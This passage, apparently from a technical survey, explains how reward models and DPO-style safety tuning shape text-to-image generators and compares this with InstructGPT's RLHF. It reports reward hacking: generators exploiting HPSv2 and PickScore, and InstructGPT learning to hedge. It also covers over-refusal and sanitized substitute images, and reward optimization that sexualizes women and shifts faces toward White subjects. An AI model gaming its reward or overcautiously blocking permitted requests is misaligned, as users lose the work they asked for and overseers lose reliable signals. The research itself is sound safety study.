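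Training with HPSv2 as the reward produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours that depicted objects and their arrangement less accurately. The measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Rewards from the detector and the vision-language model produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and lower beauty scores. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training steadier, but the colours remained unrealistic.

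Models trained with every reward produced malformed images, including twisted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training had not removed such errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one sound picture and one visibly malformed picture for the same prompt. HPSv2 gave the sound picture the higher score in 108 pairs, barely more than the 101 expected by chance. The LAION predictor did so in only 84 pairs, and ImageReward in 133, with seven ties. Training with a reward that barely distinguishes sound pictures from malformed ones does little to discourage malformed pictures.

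Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is an additional score from an existing vision-language model. The program asks the model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. Hong and colleagues did not retrain this model. They used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of the question automatically, and the result ranked the sound picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. They then added it to the existing rewards and had GPT-4o grade the trained generators on a separate set of prompts. For the larger version of Janus-Pro, the grades were:

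| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Beauty | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

HPSv2 alone made the images more beautiful but worse overall than with no training. ArtifactReward more than restored their realism but lost some of the gain in beauty. The pattern was less clear for the smaller version of Janus-Pro, where HPSv2 alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452 and ArtifactReward raised it further to 0.576. A generator could in principle also learn to produce flawed images that ArtifactReward scores highly, but the improvement under a different judge is some evidence that this had not happened.

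Denoisers can fail in a similar way. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore using Flow-GRPO. The average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but human evaluators judged the images to be of lower quality than before training. Adding a KL penalty limited the score to 21.84 and did not solve the problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with an object detector, by contrast, the penalized model reached the full reward and kept nearly all its quality. The strength of the penalty may explain part of the difference, since Mao and colleagues found that a strong penalty blocks learning and a weak one fails to prevent reward hacking.

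They instead kept correcting the reward model. Whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than a set of good reference images, they trained PickScore to rate the references higher. The final score, 22.78 on the original PickScore scale, was almost as high as with ordinary Flow-GRPO, and evaluators preferred the image quality in 70% of comparisons. Some quality was still lost relative to the untrained model. The evaluators judged beauty, quality and match with the prompt, so their judgments would not necessarily reveal a harmful change.

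### Sexualized women and changing faces

Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for harmful changes directly. They generated an image, calculated which small change to its starting noise would raise a reward model's score, made that change, and repeated the process for 100 rounds, keeping the generator's weights fixed. They used three fast generators that need only one denoising step, and several rewards, including the four described above.

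The prompts for the first experiment described ordinary situations, such as a full-body photo of a woman eating a pizza or a man riding a bike. Some also specified one of six racial or ethnic groups. A classifier assigned each image one of four levels of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and any level above "neutral" counted as unsafe. A second program measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting the face as bare skin.

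Optimizing for PickScore produced the largest increases on both measures. The share of flagged images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The paper gives these figures with a percent sign, but it calculates them by scoring each image 0 or 1 before and after optimization and averaging the differences. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. In the worst combination of generator and reward, the rate of flagged images rose by 25 percentage points. The examples include subjects losing their clothes, sexualized poses and nudity, none of which were in the prompts.

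The classifier may flag women's bodies more readily, a risk that Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge for this kind of tool, but the skin measurement makes it less likely that this explains the whole gap. The reason PickScore stands out is less clear. Its raters never had to consider harm and its data contained sexual images, but HPSv2's named criteria also left out harm, and it did not have the same effect. One possible reason is that HPSv2's prompts were cleaner. Another is that the experiment used default settings that gave each reward a different weight, so some may have influenced training more than others.

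A second experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as a doctor working in a hospital. Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noises from which the generator drew, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimized each noise for a reward and compared the faces before and after with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. After optimization for HPSv2, 89.2% of the images that had not shown a White person now showed one, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for plain CLIP. The great majority of images that started with a White person still showed one. Optimizing for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

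These starting noises came from a deliberate search, so part of the shift could be a return to what the generator usually draws for "doctor". But the direction of the shift also depended on the reward. When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimized the reward instead, people of other races mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward more images changed to show a Black person.

They also tested the scores without generating anything, using sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. The largest gender gaps were mostly for occupations and tended to follow American employment figures, with pictures of each gender scoring higher for the jobs that gender mostly holds. However, men still scored higher in a substantial number of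 mostly female occupations, and the reverse did not happen in mostly male ones. The gaps were smaller when uniforms and settings gave the reward model more context.

### Whether fine-tuning has the same effect

Optimizing the starting noise leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it isn't post-training. The original generator could already produce every picture in these experiments from some starting noise, and other users' images would stay the same. Fine-tuning on PickScore would change the weights and so could affect every image the model generates.

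There is good reason to expect fine-tuning to cause a change in the same direction, since both procedures move towards images with higher scores. If images of undressed women score higher than images of dressed women, reinforcement learning will make them more common. The drift to drawings and the loss of quality under PickScore both show that fine-tuning can pass a reward model's biases on to a generator. But the size of the effect could be quite different, because noise optimization works on each image separately for 100 rounds, whereas fine-tuning has to find changes that raise the score across many prompts, often with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

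Abdel Magid and colleagues left out fine-tuning for lack of computing power and space. The closest study they cite examined how preference tuning affects social bias in video generators, and found gender and racial preferences in the data behind HPS and PickScore. That supports the direction of the effect but not its size in image generators. The figures of 19 and 7 points come from noise optimization, so they don't show the effect of training a model on PickScore.

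### What ranking images teaches about harm

A preference reward can teach a generator to avoid a harmful image only if the raters saw a less harmful one for the same prompt and preferred it. This is because the prediction formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every image for a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. If all the images for a gory prompt are gory, the rankings show which one looks best, but not whether the generator should have drawn any of them. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group doesn't affect GRPO either, because it trains on the differences between each reward and the group's average.

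If the images differ in harmfulness, what the reward model learns depends on who chooses between them. In Pick-a-Pic, the person who wrote the prompt also picked the winner. Someone who asks for gore will presumably choose the image that shows it, which trains PickScore to reward compliance with a hostile prompt. An ImageReward annotator following the instructions would usually rank the harmless image higher, even though it left out part of the prompt.

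ImageReward had few comparisons from which to learn this, however. Deformed bodies, the most common problem its annotators reported, affected 21.14% of images. Accidental repetition came second at 3.16%, which suggests that each type of harmful content was rarer still. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the harmful content to the prompts themselves, and competing images for those prompts were probably harmful too. Annotators could also skip a limited number of tasks if gore, horror or pornography made them uncomfortable, which removed some of the comparisons that would have been most informative about harm.

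There is little evidence that ImageReward learned to avoid harm. Xu and colleagues show examples in which choosing the image with the highest score avoids toxic content, but these don't establish how often it does so. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment with SD-Turbo, one of the three generators, optimizing for ImageReward increased the share of flagged images more for women than for men. Asking raters about harm did not prevent this, even for innocuous prompts such as holding a book.

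## How tuning an image generator differs from instruction tuning a language model

Developers also use human rankings to turn a language model into an assistant. They usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to written instructions. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank the model's outputs, and developers train a reward model on the rankings and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. Developers use many of the same methods to tune image generators, but the two kinds of model differ in how they respond to prompts before tuning and in how they can respond to harmful ones.

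### Instruction tuning, RLHF and InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from web text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It wrote fluently but often didn't treat its input as a request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues gave it a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story prompts. When they asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it replied with four multiple-choice options. Both replies could plausibly follow their prompts on a web page.

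OpenAI trained GPT-3 in three stages to produce InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings on 33,000 prompts, using the same formula as ImageReward and PickScore. Finally, proximal policy optimization raised the model's reward on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty at each token for drifting from the first-stage model.

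Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The final stage of tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. GPT-3 already had most of the ability, and tuning changed how it responded to prompts.

### What pretraining has already taught

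An image generator trained on captions doesn't need to be taught to follow prompts, because its training data pairs descriptions with the images they describe. Given a prompt for a frog in ancient Greece, it will draw a frog, well or badly. DDPO and Flow-GRPO therefore start from the pretrained model, without first training it to imitate demonstrations.

Safety training therefore begins with a model that already complies with hostile prompts, because pretraining taught it to draw the harmful pictures they describe if the data contained similar ones. GPT-3 differs only in degree, since a carefully written prompt could get it to follow instructions too. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of GPT-3 with such a prompt 71% of the time.

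Demonstrations are also harder to obtain for images. Contractors can type a good answer in a few minutes, but few could produce a photorealistic picture of a safe alternative. Researchers who want such examples usually have to generate or edit them with software, so the training data reflects the kind of picture another model tends to produce.

Reinforcement learning carries over more easily from language models to image generators. A language model assigns an exact probability to each token, much as a denoiser with a random sampler does to each denoising step. In both cases, the reward comes only at the end.

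### Choosing what to draw instead

A language model can decline a harmful request, explain why and suggest something else. Contractors can write such refusals as demonstrations or rank them first when comparing responses. A plain image generator can't refuse this way because it returns an image for every prompt, even if that image is blank. Whoever tunes it therefore has to decide what it should draw instead of the harmful image.

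In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) created safe counterparts for harmful images in four categories: sexual, violent, political and disturbing. They used an editing program to redraw each sexual image under the prompt "Fully dressed person, safe for work". For the other categories, GPT-4o rewrote the original prompt into a safe version, which then guided the edit. They checked the pairs by hand to confirm that the edit had removed the harmful part and kept the layout.

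Yuan and colleagues left the generator's weights unchanged and used these pairs to train a few artificial "words", strings of numbers that the program appends to every user's prompt. But anyone fine-tuning a generator on safe targets faces the same choice, and here one short phrase determined that choice for a whole category.

Each substitute for a suppressed image has different drawbacks. Stable Diffusion's filter replaces a flagged image with a black one, which is useless but makes the intervention obvious. An unrelated scene looks like a malfunction. A clothed figure preserves most of the request but comes with no explanation, so a user who made a legitimate request for a nude study can't tell whether the clothing is an error or the result of tuning to suppress nudity.

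Evaluators have a similar difficulty, because a harmless image may mean that safety training worked or that the model could not draw what the user asked for. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) label a response as a rejection only if it contains an explicit refusal, and label other harmless responses as safe. In their tests, an open-weight model called Bagel gave safe results for 82% of image requests that threatened someone's privacy, but they note that Bagel may just be poor at drawing recognizable people.

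Training with a reward avoids naming a substitute in advance, but something still has to determine what the model draws instead. A reward that only penalizes harm gives the same score to a clothed figure, a blank canvas and a bowl of fruit. If training also includes a KL penalty, then in theory the best solution keeps harmless images in the same relative proportions as the original model did for that prompt, so the substitutes would be harmless images that the original model already sometimes produced. For a prompt that almost always yields harmful images, there may be few of these, and nobody has checked that they make sense as a reply.

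### Matching the prompt against avoiding harm

Most training also rewards images that match the prompt, partly to keep the model from drifting into blank or irrelevant ones. But when the prompt is harmful, a harmful image matches it best. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "fundamental conflict between prompt fidelity and content safety".

A mild example with invented numbers shows how a combined reward handles this. The prompt is "a boxer with a bloody nose after a fight", and the model has produced three images. One shows the boxer bleeding heavily (match 0.90, harm 0.60). Another shows the boxer with a bruise and no blood (match 0.70, harm 0.10). The last shows a vase of flowers (match 0.10, harm 0). The reward is

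R = match − w · harm

where w is the weight on harm.

| Weight w | Bleeding boxer | Bruised boxer | Vase of flowers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Bleeding boxer |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 | Bleeding boxer |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Bruised boxer |
| 8 | −3.90 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Vase of flowers |

The image of the bleeding boxer scores highest until w reaches 0.4, and then the bruised boxer does until w reaches 6. Above 6, even a trace of harm lowers the score more than ignoring the prompt does, so an image that ignores the prompt scores highest. A developer who sets w therefore chooses what the model generates in place of the harmful image, as well as how cautious it is.

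GRPO learns from every image in the group, not only the highest-scoring one. With w = 1, the mean reward is 0.33 and the advantages are about −0.16 for the bleeding boxer, 1.30 for the bruised one and −1.14 for the vase. Training would push the model away from the irrelevant vase about seven times as hard as from the bleeding boxer. If the group contained only those two images, the bleeding boxer would have the positive advantage, and training would make it more likely despite the penalty.

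Published rewards have the same form. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) scores a finished image by adding weighted terms for beauty and prompt match and subtracting a weighted unsafe score. The generator stays frozen, and the reward trains a small network that sets how strongly to steer the denoising. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) trains a system that rewrites prompts, using a reward of 1 minus the Q16 harm score plus β times the CLIP similarity to the original prompt. Because β weights the prompt match, a larger β gives safety less relative weight.

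Kumar and colleagues change what the image is compared with instead of subtracting a penalty. When a prompt looks unsafe, their reward compares the image with a version of the prompt's embedding shifted towards safe descriptions. The size of the shift is adjustable and replaces w. With no shift, the harmful image is still the best match, and with a very large shift, the original request has little effect on the reward.

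Training language models involves the same conflict. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They left training the model to refuse requests for later work. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's because it was better at following instructions.

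Tuning an image generator differs from instruction tuning a language model in how easily the reward can favour a safe output. A language reward model scores the request and the answer together, so if contractors rank refusals first, it can learn that a refusal is the best answer to certain requests. CLIP similarity can't favour safe images this way, because a clothed figure will nearly always match a prompt for a nude less well than a nude does. A preference model for images could learn to favour them if trained on suitable rankings, so the difficulty is due only partly to the medium and partly to the rewards researchers have chosen.

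### Context and written policy

A picture that would be gore in one setting can be teaching material in another. Suppose a prompt asks for a surgical wound for a nursing textbook, and the harm judge gives an accurate illustration a harm score of 0.60, the same as the bleeding boxer. If the match scores are also the same, any weight on the harm score that removes the boxer's blood also removes the wound.

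A language model can often use a clarifying question or earlier messages to establish what the user needs. It may also have a system prompt, where the service's operator sets rules separately from the user's text. Yuan and colleagues point out that text-to-image models lack system prompts and treat all text as the user's. A plain generator can respond to words such as "medical illustration", but it cannot verify the stated purpose, and a hostile user can type the same words.

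Whether a language model's output is harmful also depends on context. Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors mark outputs as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Toxic sentences that would be harmful from a customer-service chatbot could be useful for training a toxicity detector. The researchers instead asked about visible properties, such as whether the text contained violent content. Image classifiers that count exposed body parts similarly rely on visible content.

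Peng and colleagues scored each output twice, once in light of the user's intent and once alone. Their automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of edited images when given the intent, but on only 80% when given the image alone. A response has to pass both tests, so a graphic account of wounds fails even if the user wanted an objective description of a medical rescue. This rule is defensible for a general service but poor for a medical publisher. Their benchmark contains only malicious requests, so it can't be used to measure how often the rule blocks legitimate ones.

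*OVERT* (2025) measures excessive refusal with 4,600 benign prompts designed to resemble unsafe ones, alongside 1,785 unsafe prompts. It found excessive refusal widespread in the five leading text-to-image models it tested. A plain generator can't refuse, so refusals generally come from a filter or a language model in front of it. A tuned generator could be just as overcautious by returning a sanitized picture instead of refusing, which a count of refusals would miss.

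Developers can bring a written policy into a language model's training by instructing the people who produce the data. Ouyang and colleagues wrote instructions for their contractors and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Image researchers can do the same with raters, as Xu and colleagues did for ImageReward. But the generator receives only scores, pairs or target pictures, not the instructions themselves.

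A more direct method is to use a vision-language model as the judge. Black and colleagues asked theirs only what was happening in the picture, but noted that a reward could use any question and that a language model could write the questions. A developer could turn each clause of a policy into a question, such as whether the picture shows an injury and, if so, whether it is a medical diagram. The reward could then reflect exceptions that a single harm score ignores, as long as the judge answers correctly on the pictures that training produces.

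The written rules that OpenAI describes publicly operate mostly outside the generator. *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained to work directly from human-written safety specifications, which OpenAI used to find ambiguities in its policies and to help moderate prompts and images. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a similar arrangement, in which language models check a request before it reaches the generator and a monitor reasons about the prompt's intent and the content policies. OpenAI can revise these rules without retraining the generator. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), by the company's head of model behavior, describes one such revision, from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on preventing real-world harm.

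### Where the contrast weakens

Researchers train both kinds of model with KL penalties, DPO and GRPO, and both kinds exploit their rewards. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with the claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. They suspect that the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher. Similarly, HPSv2's scores led Janus-Pro to produce oversaturated colours.

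Both kinds of model can also lose abilities that the reward does not measure. InstructGPT got worse at several standard language tests during reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty lowered the reward and never fully restored two of the scores. Mixing some of the pretraining text into the training worked better. Developers of image generators could similarly keep training on captioned pictures while penalizing harmful outputs.

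Plain image generators cannot refuse a request, but some newer systems may be able to. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of the language model's own architecture, unlike the earlier DALL·E models. Such a model can in principle answer a request for a picture with a sentence. It can also use the conversation to choose a substitute image. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, according to its system card (2026).

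An image generator that includes a language model will not necessarily refuse harmful requests. Peng and colleagues found that none of the open-weight unified models they tested explicitly refused any unsafe request for an image, although Show-o2 refused 52% of malicious requests for text and Janus-Pro refused 40%. This is largely because these models generate images through a separate pipeline. In Janus-Pro's standard image mode, the program, not the model, inserts the marker that begins an image, so the model has no chance to reply in words.

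*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in commercial systems. GPT-5 gave harmful output for 26.4% of text-to-image prompts and 6.2% of text-to-text prompts. The rates for Gemini 2.5 were 44.0% and 36.4%, but its image and text results came from different models in the family. The image and text prompts also aimed at different harmful outputs, so the sizes of these gaps are only a rough guide. The way the systems refused is more informative. GPT-5 mostly refused text requests in its own words, but both systems refused image requests only by blocking them, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect additional filters.

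Training a unified model to refuse image requests in text does not remove its ability to generate those images. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro to refuse requests for one kind of picture. The model refused 89% of plain requests but could still produce valid pictures of the subject in its image mode.

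## Teaching safety from pairs of images

A model cannot learn to draw something harmless from rankings of pictures that are all gory. A developer can supply the missing comparison by pairing a harmful image with a harmless one for the same hostile prompt and marking the harmless one as better. The usual way to train on such pairs is DPO, which Esser and colleagues used to improve the images of Stable Diffusion 3.

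### From probabilities to denoising errors

DPO began as a method for language models. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise the average reward r(x, c) of an output x for a prompt c, minus β times the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference. The best solution to that problem has a known form:

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z(c)

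Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β · log[ p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ] + β · log Z(c)

A model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward, and nobody has to train a separate reward model. In the formula that ImageReward and PickScore use to predict choices, Z(c) cancels, because it is the same for both images. Writing x⁺ for the preferred output and x⁻ for the rejected one, DPO minimizes

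loss = log(1 + e^−m), where m = β · log[ p_θ(x⁺ | c) / p_ref(x⁺ | c) ] − β · log[ p_θ(x⁻ | c) / p_ref(x⁻ | c) ]

The margin m grows when the model makes the preferred output more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than the reference does. Token-based models such as Janus-Pro can calculate these probabilities exactly, although *VCE* (2025) warns that applying DPO directly to such models for safety can make fine-tuning unstable.

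A denoiser cannot calculate these probabilities in practice, so in 2023 Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which compares single denoising steps instead. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, set out the derivation. Because each step is Gaussian, the log of the ratio between two models becomes a difference between two squared errors:

log( p_θ / p_ref ) ∝ ‖ε_ref − ε‖² − ‖ε_θ − ε‖²

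A preference pair contains only finished images, without the intermediate grids, so Diffusion-DPO adds random noise ε to each of them, as in pretraining, and both networks predict that noise. Let D(x) be the tuned model's squared error on image x minus the reference's. The margin becomes

m = −K · [ D(x⁺) − D(x⁻) ]

where K combines β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. Training therefore lowers the denoising error on the preferred image relative to the error on the rejected one.

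Before training, the two models are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose K is 200, and training lowers the error on the preferred image by 0.002 and raises the error on the rejected image by 0.003. Then m = −200 × (−0.002 − 0.003) = 1, and the loss is log(1 + e^−1), or 0.313. The strength of the next update on this pair is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^m), which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly or only just correctly.

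### A lower loss with a worse picture

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. If the error on the preferred image had instead risen by 0.002 and the error on the rejected image by 0.007, the gap would still be 0.005 and the loss 0.313, but the model would have become worse on both images.

In practice, when Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO, both errors tended to rise while the gap widened, and image quality could deteriorate as training went on. This happens because both errors depend on the same weights. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the errors on the preferred and rejected images, the directions in which a change of weights raises each error fastest. If they point in similar directions, an update that raises the error on the rejected image also raises it on the preferred one.

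Fu and colleagues limit the damage by multiplying the rejected image's gradient by a factor λ. For a small update, the error on the preferred image does not rise as long as

λ · (g⁺ · g⁻) ≤ ‖g⁺‖²

For example, if ‖g⁺‖² is 1 and g⁺ · g⁻ is 2, λ can be at most 0.5. Calculating this limit over all the weights would take a lot of computation. Their program instead uses gradients with respect to the network's output, plus a safety margin, which makes the guarantee approximate.

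Their "safeguard" protects image quality and does not target harmful content, but the problem it addresses is probably worse for safety pairs. The two images in such a pair often share a scene and layout, so their gradients are likely to overlap. The rate of unsafe outputs would not reveal the damage to image quality, because a ruined picture is usually harmless.

### AlignGuard and its synthetic pairs

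*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, applied Diffusion-DPO to the same seven kinds of harm as I2P. A language model listed 723 harmful concepts under these headings. For each concept, the language model Mistral-Nemo-Instruct wrote captions of at most 15 words, under instructions to include the concept and to be offensive, violent or sexual. A language model then rewrote each caption without the harmful content, and the image generator to be trained produced images from both versions.

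The resulting dataset, CoProV2, contains 23,690 pairs of prompts with their images. Liu and colleagues used 15,690 pairs for training and kept 8,000 for testing. They replaced the prompts of an earlier dataset, CoPro, because only 23% of the images from those prompts counted as unsafe, compared with 43% for the new ones.

Training uses every pair of images twice. The model learns to draw the harmless image instead of the harmful one when given the hostile prompt, and to keep drawing what the harmless prompt describes when given that one. When Liu and colleagues left out the second use, the unsafe-output rate on CoProV2 was 16% instead of 7%, and both measures of ordinary image quality got worse.

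They also tested two alternatives for what the model should learn to draw in place of a harmful image. One was a black image, and the other was the harmful image with a warning sign on top.

| Preferred image for a hostile prompt | Unsafe-output rate | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 21% | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Harmful image with a warning sign | 16% | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Harmless counterpart | 7% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

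Training the model to imitate a refusal worked less well than training it to draw a harmless version of the scene. The black image was the worst choice on every measure. Its high FID was measured on images generated from captions of ordinary photographs, so the training also damaged results for harmless prompts. The warning sign preserved quality slightly better than the harmless counterpart but left more than twice as many unsafe images, perhaps because parts of the harmful picture remained visible.

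### Training and merging the experts

A knife is harmless in a picture of a kitchen but not in one of someone threatening another person. Liu and colleagues expected a model to learn such distinctions more easily within one category of harm, so they trained a separate LoRA, which they call a safety expert, for each of the seven categories. Training each one took about two hours on a single GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 18 hours for the larger SDXL.

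Running seven experts one after another would multiply the computation needed to generate an image, and loading them all at once can make them interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues merged them into one LoRA with a procedure called Co-Merge, which runs 100 hostile prompts through the generator with each expert in turn. For every neuron in the LoRA, Co-Merge counts how often each expert produces the strongest activation and copies the neuron's weights from the expert with the highest count. For example, if the violence expert has the strongest activation at a neuron on 60 of the prompts, the merged LoRA takes that neuron's weights from the violence expert.

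The merged LoRA had unsafe-output rates of 4% to 9% across the seven categories, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on all the data. Simply averaging the experts' weights gave an overall rate of 14%.

However, the results do not fit the idea of specialized experts very well. The expert trained only on hate reduced the rate for sexual content from 54% to 11%, while the expert trained on sexual content reduced it to 16%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood. Alternatively, choosing the most active neurons may make the merged LoRA a stronger edit overall. Strength does matter, since doubling the size of the LoRAs lowered the rate from 7% to 3%, though it also reduced image quality somewhat.

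### How much harmful output remains

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with the steering method from *Safe Latent Diffusion* and with two concept-erasure methods, ESD-u and UCE. They used Q16 and NudeNet as judges, and tested on CoProV2, on I2P, and on 932 prompts that people had written for another dataset, Unsafe Diffusion. The quality measures come from 3,000 ordinary photo captions. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

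| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Steering | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The same judges flagged 6% of the images generated from the photo captions, so 7% is close to what they would report if nothing harmful remained. The rates are higher on the two sets that Liu and colleagues did not use for training, but still less than a third of the original model's. On SDXL, AlignGuard lowered the CoProV2 rate from 49% to 9%, but the loss in quality was larger, with FID rising from 68.90 to 75.20.

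The comparison with the erasure methods is somewhat uneven, because AlignGuard trained on all 723 concepts while the other methods received only the seven category names. Liu and colleagues had first tried giving those methods all 723 concepts. In that test, UCE had an unsafe-output rate of 2%, lower than AlignGuard's, but its FID was 245.36 and its CLIPScore 3.06, so its images bore little relation to their prompts.

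They also present their results as evidence that more data helps, but the rate did not fall steadily as the data increased. It was 10% after training on a tenth of the pairs, 16% on a quarter, 17% on half, and 7% on all of them. Chance may explain some of this, since Friedrich and colleagues saw large differences between training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

*The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) each present a rival method and test AlignGuard again. Both use Stable Diffusion 1.5, the I2P prompts, Q16 and NudeNet, as the original AlignGuard tests did.

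| Measured by | Original model | With AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 36% | 11% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 35.5% | 13.2% |
| Lei and colleagues | 38.0% | 32.6% |

Lei and colleagues found almost no effect, measuring 36.3% on CoProV2 where Liu and colleagues had reported 7%. Differences in judges or prompts are unlikely to explain the gap, because Ruan's and Lei's teams obtained nearly the same I2P rate for the strong setting of the steering method, 18.8% and 18.2%. More likely, Lei and colleagues tested different weights or applied them differently. Two of the three measurements support a large reduction, but someone who downloads the method cannot assume they will get it.

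Ruan and colleagues also found that AlignGuard degraded harmless images more than Liu and colleagues had reported. On harmless prompts from Pick-a-Pic, it lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.161 to −0.106 and CLIPScore from 27.5 to 25.9.

### Changing the pairs or the loss

CoProV2 labels an image as rejected if its prompt was hostile, without checking the image itself. However, the judges flagged only about half of the images from such prompts. If the judges were right, many pairs contain two harmless images, and the model learns from whatever else differs between them.

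Ruan and colleagues also object to the pairs because rewriting a prompt can change the whole picture. The preferred image may then be duller or match the request less well, and the model learns to associate safety with poor quality. They suggest that a model trained only for safety might respond to a request for the *Sleeping Venus*, a Renaissance painting of a reclining nude, with a censored and badly drawn image.

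Their method, first released as SC-DPO and later renamed T2I-SPO, keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss and changes how the pairs are made and labelled. To make the harmless image, they start SDXL from the harmful one and guide it with a safe prompt, so that the background, composition and style survive. They produced 8,265 pairs this way and added 2,495 pairs of harmless images from Pick-a-Pic. For each image they then calculate

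R = quality − 0.15 · safety cost

and mark the image with the higher R as preferred. Quality is the PickScore. The safety cost comes from a model that they trained on about 90,000 comparisons in which GPT-4o decided which of two images was more harmful. With this weight, a difference of 10 points in safety cost counts as much as 1.5 points of PickScore. A harmful image can therefore win if it is only slightly more harmful and much better in other respects.

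On the sexual prompts in I2P, T2I-SPO had an unsafe-output rate of 4.40%, compared with 10.53% for AlignGuard. It did worse than AlignGuard across all seven I2P categories combined, at 17.07% against 13.18%. Ruan and colleagues point out that its remaining images had a lower average safety cost, but this is weak evidence because the same cost model had labelled the training pairs. PickScore may also introduce a bias, since Abdel Magid and colleagues found that optimizing for it sexualized ordinary pictures of women.

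*SafetyBPO* (Wu, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) trains the model to prefer the harmless image and adds separate negative preferences for images and text. Its supplement reports that the unsafe-output rate on I2P fell from 38% to 26% with positive image preferences alone, and to 11% with both kinds of negative preference added. Positive text preferences did not work because they gave the model no picture to reconstruct, and the images became distorted. A language model also wrote variations of each prompt with different compositions, objects and backgrounds, to make the image model less dependent on particular wordings.

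In *DETONATE*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) changed both the pairs and the loss. Their prompts are real hate speech about race, gender and disability from public platforms. They generated ten images for each prompt and used a vision-language model, with human checks, to pick out hateful and non-hateful ones. Both images in a pair therefore come from the same prompt, as in ordinary preference data, and the label describes what the image shows. The approach needs prompts for which the generator already produces a harmless image some of the time.

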